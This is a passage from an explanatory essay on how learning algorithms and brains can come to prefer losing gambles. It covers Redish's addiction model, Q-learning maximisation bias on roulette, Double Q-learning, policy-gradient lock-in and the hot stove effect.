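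Brain scans suggest that the brain learns from gambling wins as it does from other rewards. Clark describes an experiment in which one group practised a slot machine game at length before being scanned and another group did not. The practised players showed weaker responses to jackpots in two reward-related brain regions, and stronger responses to the spinning reels. The response had moved towards the event preceding the reward, as in Schultz's monkeys.

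### Redish's model of drug addiction

Many addictive drugs raise dopamine through their chemical action, whether or not the user expected the drug. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what this would do to a learner that treats dopamine as a prediction error. For a drug, he replaced the usual error with

δ = max{γᵈ[R + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

Here δ (delta) is the prediction error, R is the drug's ordinary reward, and D is the extra dopamine the drug supplies. The exponent d is the time spent in the previous state, so longer waits bring more discounting. The learner uses the larger of the two expressions after "max", so the error can never fall below D, however much reward the learner has come to expect.

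In his simulations, Redish set R to 1 and D to 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, a user who starts with an estimate of 0 gets an error of 1.025 from the first dose. The estimate climbs to 1 over the following doses. With food it would stop there, but the drug keeps producing an error of 0.025, which adds 0.0025 to the estimate each time. The estimate therefore keeps rising without limit, by 1 every 400 doses.

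This result depends on the "max". If the drug only added 0.025 to the error, the estimate would settle at 1.025, where the error reaches zero, just as it would for a slightly better meal.

The model reproduces several features of addiction. The simulated user chose the drug over another reward more often as it gained experience, but less often when the other reward was larger. Higher prices reduced its drug use, though only about half as steeply as they reduced its use of natural rewards. Real drug users also use less when prices rise, which is hard to explain if addicts will pay anything, as is popularly believed. Redish thought it highly unlikely that value rises without limit in a real brain. When he made dopamine 1% less effective with each dose, the value estimates stayed finite and the simulated user behaved similarly.

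### Testing the model

The model predicts that drugs should not show an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that is later added to the tone. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to drive learning. If the reward is instead a drug that always produces a positive error, the rat should learn about the light anyway.

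Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking did occur. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argue that cocaine was a poor choice of drug. Cocaine slows the removal of released dopamine and tends to reduce the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases the short bursts of firing that are supposed to carry the error. However, Redish based his model on assumptions about cocaine and named cocaine in his prediction.

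Jaffe and colleagues ran their own test on 134 rats, with either food or nicotine as the reward. They measured learning by how far the rats preferred a lever that turned on the second cue, with 0.5 meaning no preference. With food, the score was 0.69 in rats that had no earlier cue and 0.59 in rats that did, so the earlier cue blocked some of the learning about the second. With nicotine, the scores were 0.55 and 0.57. Neither nicotine score was reliably above 0.5, so the rats without an earlier cue may have learned too little about the second cue for there to be anything to block. This weakens the researchers' case that nicotine escapes blocking.

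Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. Their average score fell from 0.91 for the first cue to 0.74 for the second, and the drop was not statistically significant. But there were only seven of these rats, too few to show that no blocking took place, so Redish seems generous in counting the result as a success for the model.

The other predictions have had mixed results. According to the model, every dose should increase a drug's value. In 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The remaining lever should still have gained value, but the data did not fit this prediction. The model's prediction of two dopamine surges, one at a cue for the drug and another at the drug itself, has more support. Researchers have observed both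 surges, although in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward.

Evidence that rats value cocaine very highly has also weakened. Rats will press a lever many more times for cocaine than for sweetened water when each reward requires more presses than the last. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports an experiment that added a ten-minute wait after each reward, so that the stimulant effect of one dose could wear off before the next. With the wait, the rats worked only about as hard for cocaine as for sweetened water, so the stimulant effect had apparently caused much of the extra pressing.

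Redish suggests that the model may apply only to the minority of animals and people whose drug use gets out of control. That is plausible, but a test of the prediction would mean little unless researchers identified that minority beforehand. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (Dezfouli and colleagues, 2009) instead adds the assumption that long drug use raises the level of reward that the brain treats as normal. This version of the model predicts blocking with cocaine. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) calls for models that take more account of a person's circumstances and psychology.

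### Gambling without a drug

Natural rewards also raise dopamine, but by less than drugs do. Clark cites measurements in rats in which stimulant drugs raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens at least fivefold, while food raised it by 37% and sex roughly doubled it. Even a jackpot that raised dopamine as much as a drug would differ from the drug in Redish's model, because a learner can come to expect any natural reward, however large, and the prediction error then averages zero.

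The brains of people with gambling disorder also differ somewhat from those of drug users. Drug users generally have fewer available D2 dopamine receptors, but four studies found no such difference in gamblers. In another study, amphetamine released more dopamine in 12 men with gambling disorder than in healthy men, whereas people addicted to stimulants usually release less. Dopamine seems to work differently in some compulsive gamblers, but the studies are small and can't show whether the difference came before the gambling.

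Redish and colleagues later built a separate model of gambling based on how players interpret their losses. Other researchers have looked for something in gambling that might have the same effect as the drug.

### Does uncertainty release dopamine?

The most direct possible explanation is that uncertainty itself raises dopamine activity. In 2003, Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz showed monkeys pictures that signalled different chances of juice. Average dopamine activity rose gradually between the picture and the outcome. The rise was largest when the chance was 50% and absent when the monkey knew what would happen. The researchers suggested that this dopamine might help to make gambling rewarding. If so, a slot machine would trigger extra dopamine on every spin, including the losing ones.

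Niv, Duff and Dayan replied in 2005 that the gradual rise could come from averaging across trials. While a monkey is learning, prediction errors move backwards from the outcome towards the picture, and they occur at slightly different moments on different trials. Some are positive and some negative. Dopamine neurons have much less room to signal negative errors than positive ones, so the two don't cancel out in the average.

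The effect of this imbalance is easiest to see at the outcome. Let p be the chance of a reward worth 1, which is also what the monkey has learned to expect. A reward gives an error of 1 − p, and it happens with probability p. No reward gives an error of −p, with probability 1 − p. If the neurons show only a fraction c of each negative error, the average signal is

p(1 − p) − c(1 − p)p = (1 − c)p(1 − p)

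The averaged error signal is zero when the probability of reward, p, is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5, which is the pattern in the monkeys. The same imbalance between positive and negative errors applies earlier in the trial, and those errors add up to a ramp. Researchers would then see an "uncertainty signal" in the average across trials even if no single trial contained one.

If uncertainty itself releases dopamine on each trial, that dopamine could act as a reward or disturb learning. If the ramp comes from averaging, it gives no reason to gamble, as long as the rest of the brain responds correctly to the small pauses in firing. The averaged recordings alone can't show which explanation is right. The reply by Niv and colleagues is strong because it needs only a known limit on how neurons fire and explains why the ramp is largest when the chance of reward is 50%.

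### Wanting without liking

Survey answers suggest that many gamblers don't particularly enjoy gambling, and the incentive salience theory explains how someone could want an activity without liking it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied the faces rats make when they taste something pleasant or disgusting. Changing the rats' dopamine changed how hard they worked for a reward but left these expressions alone. Changing opioid activity in the brain did affect them. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine gives a reward and its cues their pull, which they call "wanting", while pleasure, or "liking", depends on other systems.

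Redish considers value in a learning algorithm closer to wanting than to liking because it guides choices. He argues that dopamine affects wanting through learning. Berridge and Robinson think dopamine can also increase a cue's pull immediately, without new learning. If so, a gambler could estimate a game's value accurately and still feel drawn to it.

A model described by Liebenow and colleagues helps show how this can happen. It learns about gains and losses separately, then subtracts the losses from the gains. For the losing machine, the estimated gains are 0.3 × $2, or 60 cents a play, and the estimated losses are 0.7 × $1, or 70 cents. The difference is −10 cents, so the player should leave. If the sight of the machine increases the pull of the gains by 20%, they count as 72 cents, which is more than the 70 cents of losses, and the player stays even though both learned estimates are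 correct.

Some evidence from gamblers fits this account. Clark describes a study in which people with gambling disorder chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, with gambling pictures in the background. They chose more impatiently when the pictures produced strong craving. In another study, compared with other men, 18 men with gambling disorder worked harder for money than for erotic pictures, and their brain responses to the erotic cues were weaker. That suggests an imbalance between kinds of reward, but it is less clear that wanting has separated from liking.

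Feeling a strong pull also isn't the same as losing all control. In *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, Holton and Berridge (2014) point out that people can't directly control their dopamine system but may still be able to control how it affects what they do.

### Lights and sounds in the rat gambling task

Experiments on rats show more directly that cues can lead to bad gambles. In the rat gambling task, a hungry rat has 30 minutes to earn sugar pellets by choosing among four holes. After a loss, it must wait before it can play again.

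| Pellets for a win | Chance of winning | Time lost after a loss | Expected pellets in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5 seconds | 295 |
| 2 | 80% | 10 seconds | 411 |
| 3 | 50% | 30 seconds | 135 |
| 4 | 40% | 40 seconds | 99 |

The last column assumes that the rat always picks the same hole and that each trial takes five seconds plus any time lost. Most rats learn to prefer the two-pellet hole, which is the best choice. The two holes with bigger prizes are bad choices because of the long waits.

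In 2016, Barrus and Winstanley added flashing lights and sounds to the wins and made them more elaborate for larger prizes. Rats trained on this version chose the two bad holes more often, although the pellets, odds and waits were unchanged. Drugs acting on the D3 dopamine receptor altered the rats' choices in this version but not in the plain one. In 2019, Langdon and colleagues fitted learning models to rats' choices and found that the lights and sounds seemed to make the rats learn less from their losses.

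*Nonhuman gamblers* (Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues, 2014) describes a related task in which rats choose between a small certain meal and a larger uncertain one. If the larger meal is five times the size, it is the worse choice once its probability falls below 20%, but rats often keep choosing it. A light accompanies the choice whether or not food follows, and Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the light itself has become rewarding. They also mention habit and insensitivity to risk as possible causes. A learner that kept updating correctly would gradually lose interest in the light as it learned how rarely food now followed.

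Experiments therefore support cues on wins more strongly than uncertainty as a substitute for the drug. The rats risk running short of sugar rather than going into debt, and they can't stake what they already have. But the experimenters could change only the cues, which is rarely possible in a casino.

### Gambling that begins with a medicine

Some people start gambling compulsively because of a drug that acts on dopamine. Medicines for Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine neurons die, include dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take these drugs suddenly develop problems with gambling, sex, shopping or eating, and the problems often fade when doctors reduce or stop the drug.

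Weintraub and colleagues published the largest early survey of these problems in 2010. Among 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease, 5.0% had problem or pathological gambling and 13.6% had at least one of the four problems. At least one problem was present in 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others. Liebenow and colleagues estimated that the odds were 2 to 3.5 times higher with an agonist. A survey at a single time can't prove that agonists cause these problems, but the recoveries after a change of drug make a causal role hard to doubt. More than four in five patients on agonists had none of the problems, so the drug must interact with something else about the person.

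The usual dopamine story needs some adjustment here. An agonist stimulates receptors for hours, through wins and losses alike, so it can't act like a burst of dopamine after each win. It might instead fill in the pauses that follow losses. If losses then taught the player only half as much as they should, the estimate V for the losing machine would settle where

0.3 × (2 − V) = 0.5 × 0.7 × (V + 1)

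The solution is about +$0.38, so a machine on which the player loses ten cents a play now seems to pay the player 38 cents a play. Even reducing learning from losses by about 15% would make the machine look worth playing.

Patients' behaviour partly supports this. In work cited by Liebenow and colleagues, patients who had developed such problems on agonists learned less from negative prediction errors than other patients did. But one of these drugs, pramipexole, increased learning from punishment in people with drug addictions. In another experiment, described by Clark, agonists strengthened brain signals for unexpected gains in affected patients and weakened them in unaffected ones. The drugs may therefore increase learning from wins in vulnerable people, reduce learning from losses, or both. Any of these would upset the balance that normally brings a gambler's average error to zero.

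### An error that learning cannot cancel

A learning algorithm's prediction error, if computed correctly, averages zero once the reward estimate is right. This holds even for a large reward, because the estimate grows to match it. An agent can therefore develop the kind of addiction Redish describes only if its programmer makes a mistake or something corrupts the error signal.

A corrupted reward, such as the carelessly designed "win" counter in the previous section, is not enough to keep the agent's estimate rising, because the agent learns to expect the extra reward.

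Redish's term acts on the error instead, and its effect depends on which plays produce it. If only wins produce it, the estimate settles at −0.10 + 0.3D, as long as this is below the $2 gain from a win. With Redish's D of 0.025, the estimate is still negative, and the agent will play only if D exceeds a third of a dollar. Even a very large D gives a finite estimate, because each loss pulls it down. If every play produces the term, including the losing ones, the error is always positive and the estimate rises forever. A drug-like signal in gambling would therefore be most dangerous if it came from the play itself, such as the spinning reels or the wait for a result.

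Programmers who use the formula also have to apply its "max" only to drugs. Redish writes that the formula becomes the ordinary rule when D is 0, but the "max" would still remove all negative errors, which the ordinary rule keeps. An agent that applied the formula literally to the losing machine would ignore every loss and eventually value each play at $2, the gain from a win.

Such faults are fairly easy to find and remove in software. An engineer can record the errors and check whether they still average above zero after long training. Once the engineer fixes the rule, further play corrects the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate inflated to $5 would fall below zero after about 40 plays on average.

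### The Snake experiment

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) is the most direct attempt to produce addiction in an artificial agent. It used the video game Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid eating seeds. Each seed makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends if it hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a "drug" that gave k times the reward of a seed but made the snake grow by u cells, which made the rest of the game harder. The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that uses prediction errors to update a table of estimated values for its actions.

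The grid was 8 cells wide and the snake began with 4 cells. A seed was worth 20 points and the discount factor was 0.9. In the baseline condition, the drug gave no points and no growth. In the second condition k was 1.5 and u was 4, and in the third k was 6 and u was 8. The researchers repeated the training 20 times for each condition.

Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that would guarantee addictive behaviour:

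(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

Here n is the width of the grid and L₀ is the snake's starting length, so the right side is the number of free cells, which is also the most seeds the snake could eat. The third condition of the experiment doesn't meet this requirement, although they state that it does. The left side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6, and the right side is 64 − 4, or 60. The drug would have to be worth more than 55 seeds. In addition, u must be larger than k, so that living on the drug yields less reward in the long run. A drug that met both requirements would add at least 56 cells to a four-cell snake in one bite, nearly filling the board.

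The agents could still have become addicted, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is far too strict because it counts all future seeds at full value. Suppose a snake eats a seed now and another every five moves. With a discount factor of 0.9, all these seeds together are worth only about 2.4 seeds now, so a drug worth six seeds is better even if it ends the game. A well-trained agent in the third condition should therefore have sought the drug to maximize its discounted reward.

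In both drug conditions, the agents ate only slightly more drug than seeds, and the difference was not significant. They also scored worse than the baseline agents. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents got stuck in a mediocre way of playing and that more exploration could fix this. The drug also made the snake grow faster, which made the game harder to learn and might explain the low scores without any addiction.

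The drug in this experiment is also an ordinary reward, only larger. Q-learning can learn to expect it, after which the prediction error averages zero, so the experiment leaves out the central part of Redish's model. It does show that simple agents can play worse, at least within the training they received, when an item gives a large immediate reward but makes the rest of the game harder. To test Redish's theory, researchers would have to apply his minimum to the prediction error itself, leave the snake's growth unchanged, and see whether the agent's preference for the drug kept increasing after it had learned the drug's point value.

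## Can a learning algorithm come to prefer a losing bet?

A learning algorithm can come to prefer a losing bet even when its reward is simply money and nothing corrupts its prediction errors. The clearest demonstration uses a casino game and Q-learning, the method used for the Snake agents in the previous section.

### Q-learning at the roulette table

Write Q(s, a) for the estimated value of action a in state s. When the action brings reward r and leads to state s′, the estimate changes as follows:

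Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

This is the update rule from the first section with one change. The "max" is the highest estimate among the actions available in the new state, so the rule updates the estimate as if the agent will do whatever looks best from then on.

In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) applied this rule to roulette. The player can place one of 170 $1 bets, such as on a single number or a colour, or end the game for $0. A single number comes up once in 38 spins on average and returns $36, so betting on it loses about 5.3 cents on average. Almost all the other bets lose the same amount. After each bet, the player returns to the same table and can bet again. The discount factor is 0.95, and the player never runs out of money.

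Stopping is the best action and is worth 0, so the correct value of a bet is −0.053 + 0.95 × 0, or about minus five cents. After 100,000 trials with a learning rate of 1/n, where n is the number of updates so far, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A value of $22.65 would be correct for a bet that made a profit of about $1.13 on every dollar, forever. With a learning rate of 1/n^0.8, which gives recent results more weight, the values were between $9.58 and $9.64.

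Van Hasselt updated all 171 actions in every trial, so no agent chose its bets or lost any money. But an agent that acted on these estimates would never leave the table, which would be self-defeating by the standard of its own reward.

### The highest of several estimates

The problem starts with the "max". Suppose an agent faces a row of machines identical to the losing machine. On each one, the player gains $2 on 30% of plays and loses $1 on the rest. The agent plays each machine once and uses the result as its estimate of that machine's value. The best action is to leave, which has a true value of 0.

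With one machine, the estimate is +2 in 30% of cases. In the other 70% it is −1, so leaving looks best. The highest estimate therefore averages 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0, or 60 cents. More machines make it worse:

| Machines | Chance that at least one wins | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $0.60 |
| 2 | 51% | $1.02 |
| 10 | 97% | $1.94 |

Each machine's estimate is right on average, at −10 cents. The error, called *maximisation bias*, comes from picking the highest estimate, which usually belongs to a machine that has paid out unusually well by chance. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. More experience reduces the bias, but slowly. After 100 plays on each of ten machines, the highest average is still about 11 cents above zero.

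Roulette has many more options, and its payoffs vary much more. With a learning rate of 1/n, the first update replaces the old estimate completely, so a bet on a number that comes up on the first trial gets a value of $35. The estimated value of being at the table is now also $35, and every bet leads back to the table. On the second trial, even a losing bet is updated towards −1 + 0.95 × 35, or $32.25. The estimated values of 170 different bets ended up within four cents of one another because nearly all of that value came from the same overestimate of future winnings.

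### Why experience barely corrects the error

Suppose the luck now stops, and every bet returns exactly its average. If all the bets have the same estimate V, the prediction error is

−0.053 + 0.95V − V = −0.053 − 0.05V

When V is $35, the estimate is $35 too high, but the error is only about −$1.80. The inflated value appears in both the target and the old estimate, so it almost cancels out.

Each update therefore multiplies the overestimate by 1 − 0.05/n. Over many trials, the product of these factors is roughly n^−(1−γ), which is n^−0.05 here, or 0.56 after 100,000 trials. An early overestimate of $40 would still be about $22.50, close to what van Hasselt found. Halving the error requires multiplying the number of trials by 2^20, or about a million.

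The discount factor makes an enormous difference, as the same formula shows:

| Discount factor | Share of an early overestimate left after 100,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 56% |
| 0.99 | 89% |

Giving weight to distant rewards usually helps an agent, but the agents that give them the most weight are also the slowest to unlearn what they learned from early luck. This conflicts with the common idea that gambling comes from impatience.

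With a rate of 1/n^0.8, a similar calculation shows an early overestimate shrinking to about a tenth of its original size. The estimated value of the bets was still almost $10 in the experiment, probably because a rate that gives more weight to recent results also gives more weight to recent luck, and the "max" keeps selecting the estimates that luck has raised. A fixed learning rate has the same problem.

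### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's remedy is to use one set of experiences to choose the best-looking action and another set to value it. Double Q-learning works like this:

1. Keep two tables of estimates, A and B.
2. Choose an action using the average of the two tables, and observe the reward and the new state.
3. Pick one table at random to update.
4. If it is A, find the action with the highest value in A in the new state.
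5. Look up that action's value in B, and move A's estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value from B.
6. If it is B, do the same with the tables swapped.

Suppose tables A and B each record a separate play at the losing machine. A's estimate for the machine is higher than for leaving only if A's play won, which happens 30% of the time. B's play is independent of A's, so B's estimate for the machine still averages −10 cents in those cases. Double Q-learning therefore estimates the value of the best action at 0.3 × (−10 cents), or −3 cents, on average, while a single table gives 60 cents. The true value is 0. Double Q-learning can underestimate it because the action with the highest estimate in A is sometimes the wrong one.

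In the roulette experiment, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning. Van Hasselt also tested both methods on a small grid where the agent did choose its own actions. Every step paid either −12 or +10 with equal probability, an average loss of 1, and the agent could end the episode and collect 5 by reaching a goal four moves away. Each step was in effect a losing bet, so the best policy was to take the shortest route to the goal. Double Q-learning earned much more per step than Q-learning, although after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting position was hardly closer to the correct value of 0.36. This can happen because an agent with poor estimates still acts well if they rank the actions correctly.

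Maximisation bias also differs from the optimism that some designers build into agents to make them explore. That optimism applies to actions the agent has rarely tried, whereas Q-learning overvalued bets even after updating their estimated values 100,000 times.

### Overestimation in deep agents

Deep Q-networks (DQNs) replace the table of values with a neural network, which lets them play video games from the screen image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that DQNs also overestimate the values of actions, even in games without any randomness. Any kind of estimation error is enough to cause this, including a network's imperfect fit to its data. If m equally good actions have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82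 for ten.

Their fix, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the next action and an older copy to estimate that action's value. It improved scores in several Atari games, but the older copy has learned from much of the same experience and shares many of the current network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in every game they plotted except Montezuma's Revenge. They trained two sets of estimates that learn from each other, as in the original Double Q-learning, but share most of the network. This reduced overestimation in 42 of 57 games and improved performance in 47.

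Giving each set of estimates its own network reduced overestimation much further and often caused underestimation. But this version's overall score was 23% better than Double DQN's, while the version with shared layers scored 31% better. Although removing the bias and playing well are related goals, achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

*ADDQ* (2025) proves that Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/n overestimates by at least a certain amount in a simple choice problem, whatever exploration method the agent uses, as long as it explores enough. This addresses the concern that updating every bet in every trial might have caused the problem in the roulette experiment. The bias grows with the number of actions and the variability of the rewards, both of which are high in a casino. It can also grow when several agents learn to act together, because every combination of their actions counts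 as a separate option. *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper limit on the bias, and this limit doubles when the number of agents quadruples.

*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) shows that the guaranteed rate at which errors shrink can be slower for overestimates than for underestimates, because the "max" in Q-learning's update passes on high estimates and ignores low ones. These are worst-case guarantees, so the difference may not appear in every training run, although it does in examples Lee constructed.

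Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe another feedback loop, which they call a self-reinforcing trap, in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. A network treats similar situations alike, so when an action earns a reward, its estimated value also rises in the next situation. The "max" then tends to select the same action there, which pushes the first estimate up again. If the agent keeps replaying that one rewarded experience, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ), the value of getting the reward at every step forever. A gambler would be making the same mistake by expecting to win every play after winning once. With γ at 0.95, a single reward of 1 would grow into an estimated value of 20.

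The evidence that this trap occurs in practice is weaker. In the Atari game *Alien*, the researchers found that the best-looking next action was often the same as the action just taken. This could happen without the trap, because successive moments of a video game look much alike and the same move is often right several times in a row. The limit also assumes that the agent replays only the win, whereas an agent at a slot machine would replay its losses too.

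### Policies that settle too early

Another family of algorithms, *policy gradient* methods, adjusts the probability of each action directly, raising it after a good result and lowering it after a bad one. If one action becomes likely enough, the agent stops trying the alternatives and no longer gets the experience that would show its choice was wrong.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that a learning algorithm can come to prefer the worse of two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. Their algorithm, natural policy gradient, compares each reward with a reference level called a *baseline*. They set the baseline to −1, so even a reward of 0 was above it, and choosing the worse arm made the algorithm more likely to choose it again.

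With a step size of 0.5 and equal chances at the start, drawing the worse arm once raises its probability from 50% to 73%. A second draw raises it to 84% and a third to 91%. A single draw of the better arm would then cause a huge correction, but there is about a 24% chance that the agent never draws it at all. In the experiment, the share of runs that settled on the worse arm rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. The payouts were fixed, so chance affected only which arm the agent drew.

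Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 fixes the problem in this example, because the better arm then counts as a success and the worse one as a failure. A more general remedy is to make the agent try every action with at least some minimum probability and to correct the updates for the extra tries.

Lucky payouts can have the same effect. Suppose an ordinary policy gradient agent without a baseline chooses each round between playing the losing machine and sitting out. It plays with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its preference for playing. After each play, d changes by 2α(1 − p)r, where r is the reward. The agent starts with d = 0, so p = 50%, and its learning rate α is 10, which is very high for rewards of this size.

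If its first play wins, d jumps to 20, and the chance of sitting out falls to about two in a billion. Since 1 − p is now almost zero, each later loss barely changes d, and the agent needs roughly 240 million plays to become indifferent again. If its first play loses, d drops to −10, and the agent plays only about once in 22,000 rounds. The first play therefore leaves 30% of such agents gambling on almost every round and 70% almost always abstaining. With a learning rate of 1, by contrast, a first win raises the chance of playing to 88%, a loss on the next play lowers it to 85%, and the agent keeps learning.

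*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that such an agent always finds the best action eventually, whatever its constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. But this can take a long time. In a test with four actions and ten runs per learning rate, every run did well at rates of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one run at a rate of 100 and three at a rate of 1,000 were still stuck near a worse action.

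Some faster methods are not guaranteed to find the best action. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, proved that natural policy gradient can settle permanently on any action, including the worst, even when rewards contain no noise. They also found that, without outside information, any method whose error shrinks faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps, must have some chance of never reaching the best action. Running several copies and keeping the best one reduces this risk.

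Casino games are a difficult case for these methods because the house takes only a few cents from each dollar, so playing and leaving have similar values. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) guarantees low total losses only for learning rates that are small compared with the gaps between actions. This restriction may come from the proof rather than the algorithm. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) limits the learning rate based only on the number of actions, but it analyses an idealised version where learning is continuous.

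### Does an early big win create problem gamblers?

Many accounts of problem gambling begin with a big win soon after the person started. On this view, the gambler learns from the win to expect more, and years of losses fail to undo the lesson. Some of the algorithms above behave this way. In the following table, a learner wins $2 on its first play of the losing machine and then loses exactly the average amount, ten cents, on every later play.

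| Learner | Further plays before it stops preferring the machine |
|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate of 0.1, looking at one play at a time | 11 |
| Plain average of all results | 21 |
| Q-learning with rate 1/n and discount factor 0.95 | about 1.6 million |
| Policy gradient with learning rate 10 | about 240 million |

An early win therefore makes a learning agent gamble persistently only if the agent also learns in a way that ignores later losses. Plain averaging gives the first win no more weight than any other result, while Q-learning includes the win in its estimates for all future plays.

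Gamblers' stories about early wins are weak evidence that such wins lead people to gamble compulsively, because people who win early are more likely to keep playing. Every simple learner from the first section that is still playing after the first round must have won that round, yet none becomes a compulsive gambler. People who have gambled for years may also remember a first big win better than a first loss.

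Experiments have given the hypothesis little support. Kassinove and Schare's 2001 study, discussed earlier for its near misses, also varied big wins and found no clear effect on how long people kept playing. Weatherly and colleagues (2004) gave some players a big win on their first play and others a big win slightly later. Those who won on their first play tended to quit sooner. These results fit the first two learners in the table better than the last two.

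But laboratory wins don't closely resemble real ones. *Non-problem gamblers show the same cognitive distortions while playing slot machines* randomly assigned players to win fifty times their stake either within the first 30 spins or later, but the winnings were only virtual credits. A large win of real money can pay for months of further gambling and change how someone sees their own luck. A single session can't test those effects, so the hypothesis could still be right about some people.

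### The hot stove effect

Simple learners more often make the opposite mistake of avoiding a winning bet. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that sits on a hot stove will later avoid cold ones too. A learner that underestimates an option stops trying it and never discovers the error, whereas it would correct an overestimate by trying the option again.

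A learner that overestimates a losing machine plays it, and the resulting losses lower the estimate until the learner stops. Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 considers one play at a time and has correctly valued the machine at −0.10. It has stopped playing, but it tries once more by chance. A win raises its estimate to −0.10 + 0.1 × 2.10, or 0.11, so it starts playing again. One loss then changes the estimate by 0.1 × (−1.11), which brings it just below 0, and the learner stops.

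Quitting after bad luck is the right decision on a losing machine, but it means missing out on winnings when the bet is good. If the prize rises from $3 to $4, the player gains 20 cents a play on average. The simple learner from the first section still has a 70% chance of leaving after one play, and in the long run about 88% of such learners abandon the machine.

The effect occurs even if the learner only samples less after a bad start, rather than quitting altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of an option whose payoffs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. Across many learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% are below zero. The bias is downward because ten new results dilute a good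 start but only one dilutes a bad start. With a standard deviation of 5 the bias grows to −0.705, so these learners will seem to dislike risk even if their reward doesn't penalise it.

Ideal statistical reasoning removes only part of the problem. Denrell shows that learners are right on average if they start with accurate expectations about the options they might meet and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. But if they take more samples when their first impression is good, most still end up with a belief below the average for such options, and a few large overestimates balance these many small underestimates.

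The hot stove effect couldn't operate in van Hasselt's roulette experiment, because every trial updated the value of every bet, whether the bet looked good or bad. An agent that chooses its own bets will test the ones it overvalues, and van Hasselt notes that this can reduce Q-learning's bias. At a row of ten losing machines, the simple learner would try each one and leave after about 100 plays on average. The extra machines increase its loss from $1 to $10, but it still leaves. Overestimates are harder to correct in Q-learning with a high discount factor, because all the bets share the overestimate and testing one corrects only a small part of it.

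## Why do repeated losses fail to end the behaviour?

The learners in the previous section treat every loss as information about the same bet that produced earlier wins, but people and animals don't always learn that way. They may keep responding long after rewards stop. Even after *extinction*, the decline of a learned behaviour once its rewards end, the behaviour can return at once in certain places.

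### Unreliable rewards and slow extinction

In 1939, Lloyd Humphreys trained people to blink at a light by following it with a puff of air. One group got the puff on every trial, and another got it on a random half of them. When the puffs stopped, the second group kept blinking for longer. Many later experiments found the same with rewards. This became known as the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*, in which a behaviour continues for longer after its rewards stop if those rewards were unreliable.

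*Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) tested the effect on a simulated slot machine. The 122 participants could gamble or skip on every trial. A losing play cost 3p and a winning play brought 20p on average. The machine paid out on 30% of plays for some people and 70% for others, so gambling was profitable at either rate. Once a player had won £10, the machine stopped paying out without warning for the last 50 trials.

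According to the statistical model that the researchers fitted to the results, a typical player then gambled on this many of the 50 trials:

| Pause between trials | After a machine that paid on 30% of plays | After a machine that paid on 70% of plays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 19 | 8 |
| 10 seconds | 26 | 6 |

The effect is large, but the groups also differed in how much they had played. At these payouts, winning £10 takes about 250 plays on the 30% machine and about 75 on the other, so some of the persistence could be habit. James and colleagues also cite an experiment in which frequent gamblers took longer than recreational gamblers to give up after unreliable rewards. Heavy gambling might cause this, or it might attract people who already learn this way.

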